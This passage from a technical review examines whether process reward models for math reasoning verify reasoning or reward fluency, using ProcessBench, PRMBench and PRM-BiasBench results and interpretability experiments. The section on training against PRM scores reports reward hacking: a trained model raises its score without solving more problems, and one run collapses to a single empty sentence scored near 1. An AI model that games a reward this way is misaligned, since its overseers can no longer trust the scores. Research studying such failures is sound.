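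| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| First half removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Second half removed | 64.6 | 64.5 | 29.7 | 32.6 |
| Different question | 65.4 | 64.7 | 23.2 | 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge coherence and make little use of the question. The results for Skywork-PRM-7B support this conclusion, since the model kept 2.8 of its 3.0 points of improvement without the question. The Llama models lost more. Selection with the Llama PRM improved accuracy by 8.2 points with the question and 6.3 without it, so the question accounted for almost a quarter of the improvement. For the Llama outcome model, the question accounted for 3.0 of the 10.4 points.

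Even a small loss does not prove that a PRM ignores the question when it has one. Most solutions repeat the important numbers and state the goal, so the model can often reconstruct the problem from the steps. In the invented example, the line "There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6 in this range" reveals nearly the whole problem.

The row for a different question, however, shows that the Llama models do compare the solution with the question. When given the wrong question, they chose slightly worse than no selection at all, whereas a model that ignored the question would have been unaffected. A wrong question also misleads them more than a missing one.

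The experiment is most relevant to missing conditions, because a PRM cannot check a condition that appears only in the question without using the question. A PRM that chooses almost as well without the question probably checks few such conditions. This is consistent with the high false-positive rates for missing conditions on PRMBench, but Xu and colleagues did not test the Qwen PRMs in the earlier table or plant errors in the steps.

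### Jumps to the right answer

None of the three benchmarks has a separate category for a correct answer that appears without a derivation. In ProcessBench, experts could mark such a jump as a missing justification, but the benchmark does not separate these jumps from other naturally occurring errors.

The solution to the sum of sines problem contains a step that does not follow. After saying that the detour did not help, it gives the correct answer, x = 1/8, without calculating the product. Both PRMs gave high scores to most of the detour but low scores to this line. Math-Shepherd gave it 35.8 and ReasonEval-7B gave it 6.3, the lowest score that either gave to any line in the solution.

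This single case is weak evidence. Both PRMs may have given the jump a low score because it came right after an admission that the work was no use. They also gave low scores to the line after the jump, which the benchmark counts as correct. A jump with a smoother introduction, such as "Simplifying gives x = 1/8", might have scored higher.

Xu and colleagues tested the most extreme jump, an answer with no steps at all, by removing everything but the answer. This changed the smallest PRM's scores more than any other removal did, so that PRM clearly responds to the presence of a derivation. They did not try the harder test of a solution that keeps several sound steps but omits the decisive one.

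A direct test would take a correct solution, delete a step the answer depends on, and leave the answer in place. In the invented problem, that is the step that finds the 8 shared numbers. If the PRM gives "so the answer is 33" the same score with and without that step, it is rewarding the answer and not the inference. Deleting the same kind of step from a solution with a wrong answer would show whether the PRM gives high scores despite gaps only when the answer is right.

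### Judges that reason before scoring

A PRM that outputs a number straight away has to detect a missing condition or an unsupported jump in a single pass. A model that first writes out its reasoning can redo the calculation and list what the step needs. Zheng and colleagues compared both kinds of judge by prompting general language models to criticise each solution paragraph by paragraph. These are results on Omni-MATH, with Zhang and colleagues' figures for Qwen-PRM-7B added:

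| Judge | Reasons first | Errors found | Flawless solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | no | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | no | 55.2% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vote of eight | yes | 6.9% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, vote of eight | yes | 36.6% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | yes | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, one attempt | yes | 29.5% | 41.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, vote of eight | yes | 55.7% | 68.0% |
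| o1-mini | yes | 74.8% | 91.7% |

Writing out reasoning helps a model find errors when it reasons well. The prompted 7-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning but found hardly any errors. o1-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically for reasoning, found far more errors than any PRM in the table. It also passed more of the flawless solutions, so catching fluent errors does not have to mean rejecting more correct work.

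The open reasoning model QwQ needed eight attempts to match Qwen-PRM-7B at finding errors, and it still accepted fewer flawless solutions. QwQ generates a long text in each attempt, while Qwen-PRM-7B scores all the steps in one pass. This difference matters when a search or training run must score millions of steps.

ThinkPRM and GenPRM are PRMs trained to write out their reasoning before judging a step. According to the PRMBench figures from Agrawal and colleagues given earlier, ThinkPRM catches about 2,600 more wrong steps than Qwen-PRM-7B but also rejects about 8,500 more correct ones. GenPRM catches about 5,700 more wrong steps than Qwen-PRM-7B but rejects about 30,000 more correct ones. In total, GenPRM rejects almost half of all the correct steps.

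These PRMs may simply be stricter. On the bell-curve estimate used earlier for PRISM, the scores of correct and wrong steps are 1.18 standard deviations apart for Qwen-PRM-7B, 0.99 for ThinkPRM and 0.70 for GenPRM. By this rough measure, neither ThinkPRM nor GenPRM, which both reason before scoring, is better than Qwen-PRM-7B at telling correct steps from wrong ones.

ProcessBench gives a different result. GenPRM's 7-billion-parameter version reached an average F1 of 75.2 there, slightly above Qwen-PRM-7B's 73.5, which it could not have done if it had rejected half of the correct steps. ProcessBench's steps are paragraphs that a language model has regrouped into complete pieces of reasoning, while PRMBench keeps the short lines of PRM800K, such as "That's the final answer." A PRM that looks for a complete argument may reject a short line because it proves nothing. PRMBench's redundant steps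 also raise the score of a PRM that rejects true lines. It is unclear which of these differences explains GenPRM's results.

Progress on natural errors since early 2025 has been uneven. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compared several PRMs on ProcessBench in September 2026, and the strongest overall was still Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Zhang and colleagues had released in January 2025. The paper's own method beat it by 4.2% on the MATH part despite training on far fewer step labels. A PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very badly. On PRMBench, PRISM scored 68.0 in 2026 with a tenth of the parameters of Qwen-PRM-72B, which had scored 68.2 the year before.

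## Whether wording itself raises the score

Tiwari and colleagues found that rewording an ordinary solution barely changes its PRM score, but that training a language model on PRM scores can produce text whose score depends partly on its exact wording. They conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors" and do not really verify reasoning, which is a stronger claim than their experiments support. Other researchers have looked for the cause inside PRMs, but nobody has yet shown that an internal feature both represents a style of writing and raises the score.

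### How to recognize a fluency detector

A pure fluency detector would score a solution by how well it reads, whatever the mathematics. A pure verifier would do the reverse. Some edits can tell the two apart and others can't:

| Edit | Fluency detector | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution in equally good prose | no change | no change |
| Reword it in clumsy prose | score falls | no change |
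| Add a well-written false step | no change | score falls |
| Change the numbers in the question only | no change | score falls |

Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o reword solutions that language models had already written competently. In one example, "Compute the sum of the first three terms" becomes "Add the initial three numbers together". None of the edits was meant to make a solution read badly. Stable scores under these edits are therefore consistent with a PRM that ignores style, but also with one that scores only how well a solution is written.

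The edits that damage a solution, or its match with the question, are more informative.

### Scores before and after an edit

Tiwari and colleagues built the benchmark PRM-BiasBench, which applies eight kinds of edit to solutions from ProcessBench. The table gives the mean change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edit | Qwen-PRM-7B | Skywork-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| *Meant to preserve meaning* | | |
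| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| *Meant to corrupt* | | |
| Different question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption added | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
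| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Rewording moved the average score by 0.04 at most, and always downwards. The corruptions moved it by between 0.07 and 0.85.

The strongest evidence that these PRMs don't score fluency alone comes from changing only the numbers in the question. In one example, Jeff walks 8 miles to work instead of 3, but the solution still begins with 3 miles. The solution reads as well as before because its text is unchanged, yet this edit lowered Qwen-PRM's scores by 0.85 on average and Skywork-PRM's by 0.45. Both PRMs must be comparing the solution with the question in some way.

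The smallest drop, 0.07 for Qwen-PRM when the question is missing, is not clearly a failure. Removing the question does not make the solution wrong, and the PRM can often reconstruct the problem from the steps, as Xu and colleagues' results also suggested.

Skywork-PRM's small reaction to false assumptions is more worrying, but it doesn't have to come from fluent wording. In Tiwari and colleagues' example, GPT-4o inserts the assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20, and the calculation continues as before. They treat Skywork-PRM's score for the last step as an estimate of the chance of success. If the assumption doesn't affect the answer, it should hardly change that estimate. The PRM then overrates the step's validity, but for the same reason that a value model overrates 12 × 8 = 98. For Qwen-PRM they use the minimum step score, so one low-scoring step is enough to lower the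 whole solution's score.

These averages are also a poor guide to whether better wording could raise a score. Scores cannot fall below 0, so an average drop of 0.85 means Qwen-PRM gave the original solutions at least 0.85 on average. If Tiwari and colleagues reworded the same solutions, most of the scores had little room to rise. A fairer test of whether wording inflates scores would start from solutions with middling scores, or from wrong ones.

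This may partly explain why the results differ from those of *CoLD*, where wordier versions of a step consistently scored higher. *CoLD* compared single steps, whereas the minimum can rise only if the lowest step score rises. *EST-PRM*, which averaged the step scores, also found that words of certainty inflated scores somewhat.

A small average change in score can still reorder solutions. If many solutions score close to 1, a shift of 0.03 can decide which one Best-of-N keeps. *reWordBench*, by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, tests ordinary reward models, which score whole responses, with edits that should preserve either the meaning or the ranking. PRM-BiasBench has no comparable measure of ranking.

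### How the edits were checked

GPT-4o both wrote and checked the edits. People then reviewed only the pairs whose score changed by more than 0.5, and Tiwari and colleagues dropped those found to be faulty.

This procedure affects both halves of the table. For rewordings, it removes faulty pairs with large score changes but keeps those with small ones, which pulls the results towards zero. For corruptions, nobody checked the pairs whose scores hardly changed. Some of those edits may have been harmless, for instance because the added assumption happened to be true in that problem. A nearly unchanged score would then be correct, but the benchmark would count it as a miss.

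One of the paper's examples shows how easily a fluent mistake goes unnoticed. It illustrates adding words to a step that divides both sides of 8x = 12 by 4 and concludes that x = 3, when the correct value is 1.5. The short and long versions contain the same mistake, so the edit preserves correctness, but neither version is a valid step.

### The text and the table disagree

For two of the corruptions, the written account does not match the table.

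When the solution belongs to a different question, the text describes Skywork-PRM as reliable, with most of its score changes near −0.8, and Qwen-PRM as mostly failing to detect the mismatch. In the table, however, Qwen-PRM's average drop is larger, at 0.32 compared with 0.20 for Skywork-PRM. The text and the table can't both be right about Skywork-PRM, because with a mean change of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, at most 15% of the solutions can have lost 0.8 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution.

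One figure caption says that Qwen-PRM misses false assumptions, but the table shows an average score drop of 0.78 for these edits. The main text describes a split, with many scores falling by a full point and many others hardly changing, which is compatible with the table. If every score fell by either 1 or 0, that average would mean that 78% fell by 1, so Qwen-PRM would catch most of these edits.

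Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs because, they say, the two they tested fail in complementary ways. But in the table, Qwen-PRM reacted more strongly than Skywork-PRM to every corruption except removing the question, so there is little sign that Skywork-PRM would detect corruptions that Qwen-PRM misses.

These edits are not the main basis for the label "fluency detector". In the 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark, Tiwari and colleagues called PRMs "generally robust to superficial edits" and criticized them only for missing corrupted reasoning. The 2026 paper added experiments that optimize against the PRM.

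### Training a model on the scores

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen language model on problems from the 2024 AIME, with the PRM's score as the only reward. The training method samples a group of solutions to each problem and makes the model more likely to write those that score above the group's average.

With Skywork-PRM-1.5B, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems. With Qwen-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%.

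The runs show that a model can greatly raise its PRM score without solving more problems. They are weaker evidence that PRM rewards are useless for training. The language model could solve almost none of these problems before training, so even a perfect PRM would have had few correct solutions to reward. The experiment also lacked a comparison run that rewarded correct answers, which might have failed too. On easier problems, Wang and colleagues improved accuracy by training on PRM scores.

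### What the 43% measures

Tiwari and colleagues had the model solve problems from the 2025 AIME, then reworded its solutions and scored them again to find out what it had learned from Skywork-PRM-1.5B.

| Solutions | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

They attribute the part of the gain that rewording removed to style:

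(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%.

They call the rest of the gain, from 0.246 to 0.472, the content component. But this part can hardly reflect correctness, because accuracy stayed below 4% during training. It may come from other superficial properties that rewording doesn't change, such as length, the number of equations, or an ending that looks like a finished solution. If so, the superficial share would be larger than 43%.

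It could also be smaller. Rewording can change more than style, especially when a solution makes little sense and it is hard to say what preserving its meaning would involve. GPT-4o might tidy up a muddled argument, leave out a line or make a mistake easier to see. Tiwari and colleagues describe a check for such changes in the benchmark but report no results from such a check on these solutions.

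The test also lacks a control, because they did not reword the solutions from before training. If rewording lowered the score of any solution from this model by 0.05, before or after training, only 0.119 of the drop would be due to training, or 30% of the gain.

Another difficulty is that training selects text for its score. If the model has learned phrases that happen to score unusually well, almost any change will lower the score, even one that doesn't affect fluency. Replacing one word with an equally elegant synonym could be enough. Skywork-PRM scores a solution by its last step, so a few words near the end may matter more than the style of everything before them.

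The 43% is therefore the share of the gain that disappeared under one way of rewriting the text. This is good evidence that the reward depended on more than the mathematics, but it does not measure how much of the reward was for fluency.

### Collapse to one opening sentence

The model trained with Qwen-PRM-7B ended up answering every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

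Similar sentences fooled many of the judges in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. But Qwen-PRM's developers trained it to find wrong steps, and the sentence contains no error, so a score near 1 is too high only if the score is meant to measure progress.

Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum step score as the reward, which encouraged this outcome. An additional step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the safest solution is a single empty step. Gao and colleagues added the step scores up instead, which rewarded extra steps, and their model learned to write as many empty ones as it could.

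It is unclear whether this particular wording mattered. Language models often begin solutions with such a sentence, so training may have reinforced it only because it was the easiest harmless text to find. "The problem is about numbers" might have scored just as well. A reward that required a final answer would have ruled out both sentences.

### Stable for most rewordings, inflated by a few

Rewording moved Skywork-PRM's scores by 0.04 or less in the edit tests but by 0.169 after training. One reason may be that the edit tests used the 7-billion-parameter version and the training test used the 1.5-billion version, which may be easier to mislead. In a separate adversarial attack, Tiwari and colleagues inflated the smaller model's scores far more than those of either 7-billion-parameter PRM.

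The results would be compatible even for a single PRM, because an edit test measures the effect of a typical rewording and training looks for the best one. Rephrasing changed Skywork-PRM-7B's scores by −0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Suppose that the changes follow a bell curve and that the original score leaves room to rise. A single rewording would then usually make little difference, but someone who tried many and kept the highest-scoring one would do better:

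| Rewordings tried | Expected change for the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 |
| 10 | +0.06 |
| 100 | +0.11 |
| 1,000 | +0.14 |

Training can go further than this because it isn't restricted to small changes. If a phrase raises the score, later solutions will contain it more often, and training can then reinforce additions that raise the score further.

How much wording matters depends on how the PRM is used. When Best-of-N chooses among eight solutions, wording will mostly decide between solutions that already score about the same. Guided search chooses at every step, so a preference for certain wording has more chances to affect the result. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection thousands of times and changes the model that writes the text, so a PRM can pass PRM-BiasBench's rewording test and still be unsafe as the only reward in training.

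### A PRM on text from reasoning models

Wording could also matter when a PRM scores text in a style that was rare in its training data, such as the long, informal working that reasoning models write before their answers. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) asked a reasoning model to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. It quickly found the answer, −50, by pairing the terms. It then checked the method on sums of four, two and six terms, looked for another approach and later checked a sum of ten. An ordinary mathematics model, Mathstral-7B, reached the same answer in a few lines without checking it.

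Dontsov and colleagues used Qwen-PRM-7B to guide three reasoning models and four ordinary ones. At each step, the language model wrote five possible next paragraphs, and the one with the highest score became part of the solution. These are the accuracies without and with guidance, in percent:

| Language model | OlympiadBench | MATH (500 problems) | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning models* | | | |
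| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |
| *Ordinary models* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |

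Guidance helped the ordinary models in all twelve cases. It lowered the reasoning models' accuracy in eight of nine cases, though several of these drops are only about a point. In the ninth, the DeepSeek-R1 model's accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 24% to 41.5%, higher than the 32% it reached without guidance when only one of four attempts had to succeed. Dontsov and colleagues write that guidance "consistently" fails to improve reasoning models, but unless the 41.5% is an error, it helped a great deal in this case.

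They think the PRM relies on superficial features of the text, and that the reasoning models' unfamiliar formatting makes its scores unreliable. They suspect the thinking text is the cause because guidance helped DeepSeekMath, which also went through reinforcement learning but does not write long passages of thinking.

However, guidance could fail on this text even with a PRM whose scores did not depend on style. If all five candidates are valid checks of an answer that is already correct, choosing the most valid one does not help. Guidance from a PRM that scores steps by their errors may also discard a wrong first attempt that the model would have corrected later, and keep a cautious paragraph that makes no progress.

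### What the PRM's internal activity can and cannot show

To test their explanation, Dontsov and colleagues fitted a linear formula for each of Qwen-PRM's 28 layers, the stages through which it processes text. Each formula uses the activity in that layer to predict the PRM's final score for a step. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in scores that the formula accounts for.

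On text from ordinary models, R² was near zero in the early layers and rose mainly in the second half of the network. On text from reasoning models, it was already above 0.6 at the second layer. Early layers mostly handle individual words and short phrases, so a high R² there suggests that the score correlates with fairly simple properties of the text.

This is the best evidence in the study that surface features matter, but it is a correlation. The early layers might reveal whether a step is a bare calculation or a sentence of planning, and those two kinds of steps may deserve different scores. The prediction also doesn't show whether unfamiliar formatting raises or lowers scores.

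Dontsov and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to try to identify the properties. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any point in the text. Researchers look at the passages where a feature is most active to infer what it represents.

At layer 15, they had 32,768 features. For each feature, they compared its average activity on the two kinds of text:

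preference = activity on reasoning text / (activity on reasoning text + activity on ordinary text).

A feature that is equally active on both has a preference of 0.5. They kept features that scored above 0.7 in most of their comparisons, and 50 remained after further statistical tests. Forty of these responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and special characters. The other ten responded to mathematical content, such as the words "remainder" and "slope" or the way solutions are organized.

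The evidence does not support Dontsov and colleagues' conclusion that the PRM "has learned to detect stylistic signatures rather than evaluate mathematical validity". They chose features that were more active on reasoning-model text, not features that raised or lowered scores. The two kinds of text they compared differ in formatting, so a search for features that tell them apart will find formatting features in almost any language model. The 50 features they chose are also only 0.15% of the total. They did not switch any of them off to test whether scores changed, so all 40 formatting features could be active without affecting the scores.

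Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give further reason for caution. They studied general language models, not PRMs, and chose features in a similar way, by comparing reasoning text with ordinary web text. Inserting a few words associated with each feature into ordinary text activated 45% to 90% of the chosen features, depending on the model, the layer and the dataset. They examined 248 of the remaining features more closely and found none that reliably tracked reasoning.

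Their explanation is that a word such as "wait" looks the same every time, while the same reasoning can take many forms. Sparse autoencoders are trained with a penalty for every active feature, and representing the repeated word incurs less of it than representing all the variation in the reasoning. A model may therefore represent reasoning well, spread over many features, while this method finds mostly surface cues. Finding 40 formatting features out of 50 is about what one might expect from the method, even for a PRM that judged mathematics well.

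### Removing a suspected bias from the score

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, went a step further and changed features inside two PRMs to see how the scores responded. (This is a different group from the one behind PRMBench.)

They begin with a causal model in which X is the reasoning, Y is its label, and Z is a property unrelated to correctness, such as a common phrase or the length of a step. Z affects how the reasoning is written, and they assume that annotators or labelling programs give better labels when Z is present. Z is then a confounder, a common cause that makes the reasoning and the label correlate for a reason unrelated to correctness.

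A PRM trained on such labels learns

E[Y | X] = Σ_z E[Y | X, Z = z] · P(Z = z | X).

If steps with the property nearly always get good labels and steps without it nearly always get bad ones, this reduces to

E[Y | X] ≈ P(Z = 1 | X),

which means that the PRM only detects whether the property is present. That would be a pure fluency detector if Z were fluency. But the assumption is extreme, since it leaves correctness with almost no influence on the labels. As the section on annotators found, nobody has shown that labels favour style even slightly. The study that Song and colleagues cite for it, by Zhang and colleagues, mainly criticizes rollout labels for crediting errors from which the completer can recover.

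The proposed remedy is to ask how the PRM would score the same step with and without the property, and to average the results with fixed weights:

adjusted score = Σ_z E[Y | X, Z = z] · P(Z = z).

The only change is that the weights no longer depend on the step. With invented scores and equal weights, it works like this for two attempts to find the overlap between the multiples of 4 and of 6:

| Step | Score with the property | Score without it | Adjusted score |
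|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: the overlap is the multiples of 24 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Right: the overlap is the multiples of 12 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

If only the wrong step has the property, the PRM gives it 0.95 and the right step 0.75, so a search would choose the wrong one. After the adjustment, the right step scores higher, at 0.87 to 0.65. But the wrong step still scores above 0.5, and if it had been written without the property, the adjustment would have raised its score from 0.35 to 0.65. The method can therefore correct the ranking of steps without making each score accurate.

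A program can't remove a style from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged, so Song and colleagues made the change inside the PRM. They trained sparse autoencoders on Math-Shepherd and Qwen-PRM-7B and looked for features connected with steps the PRMs scored too highly. They then replaced those features' activity with a range of typical values, ran the rest of the PRM's calculation for each value, and averaged the resulting scores, weighting each by how common its value was.

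Using the adjusted scores in a guided search with three language models raised accuracy in all twelve combinations of language model, PRM and problem set. The average gain was 2.9 points on MATH, from 57.3% to 60.2%, and 1.6 points on GSM8K, from 77.9% to 79.5%. On MATH, the gain was larger with Math-Shepherd (3.4 points) than with Qwen-PRM (2.3 points).

The gains suggest that the adjustment does something useful, but not that it removes a bias towards style. Song and colleagues chose the features whose average activity differed most clearly between wrong steps with high scores and all other steps. Every step in the first group is wrong, while many in the second are correct, so a feature could differ because it responds to a topic where mistakes are common, or to a kind of mistake, rather than to wording. Comparing wrong steps that scored high with wrong steps that scored low would have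 avoided much of this problem.

Song and colleagues write that sparse features align with symbolic calculations, common logical steps or "spurious patterns", but in the main text they do not name a phrase or style that any selected feature represents. They showed only that the selected features' activity differs on overrated steps and that changing it lowers the scores of those steps slightly, by about 0.04 on average. Changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the selected ones do influence the score. They did not report search accuracy with random features, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on the selection.

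Their main example of an overrated step has the same ambiguity. A solution states that 5 ≤ x ≤ −5 and 4 ≤ y ≤ −4, which no numbers can satisfy, yet the PRM gives the step 0.973. The line contains hardly any prose, and with the limits swapped it would be an ordinary pair of inequalities. The PRM may have failed to detect that the limits were in the wrong order, which is a mathematical failure and not necessarily a preference for fluent writing. A reduction of 0.04 would still leave the step at about 0.93.
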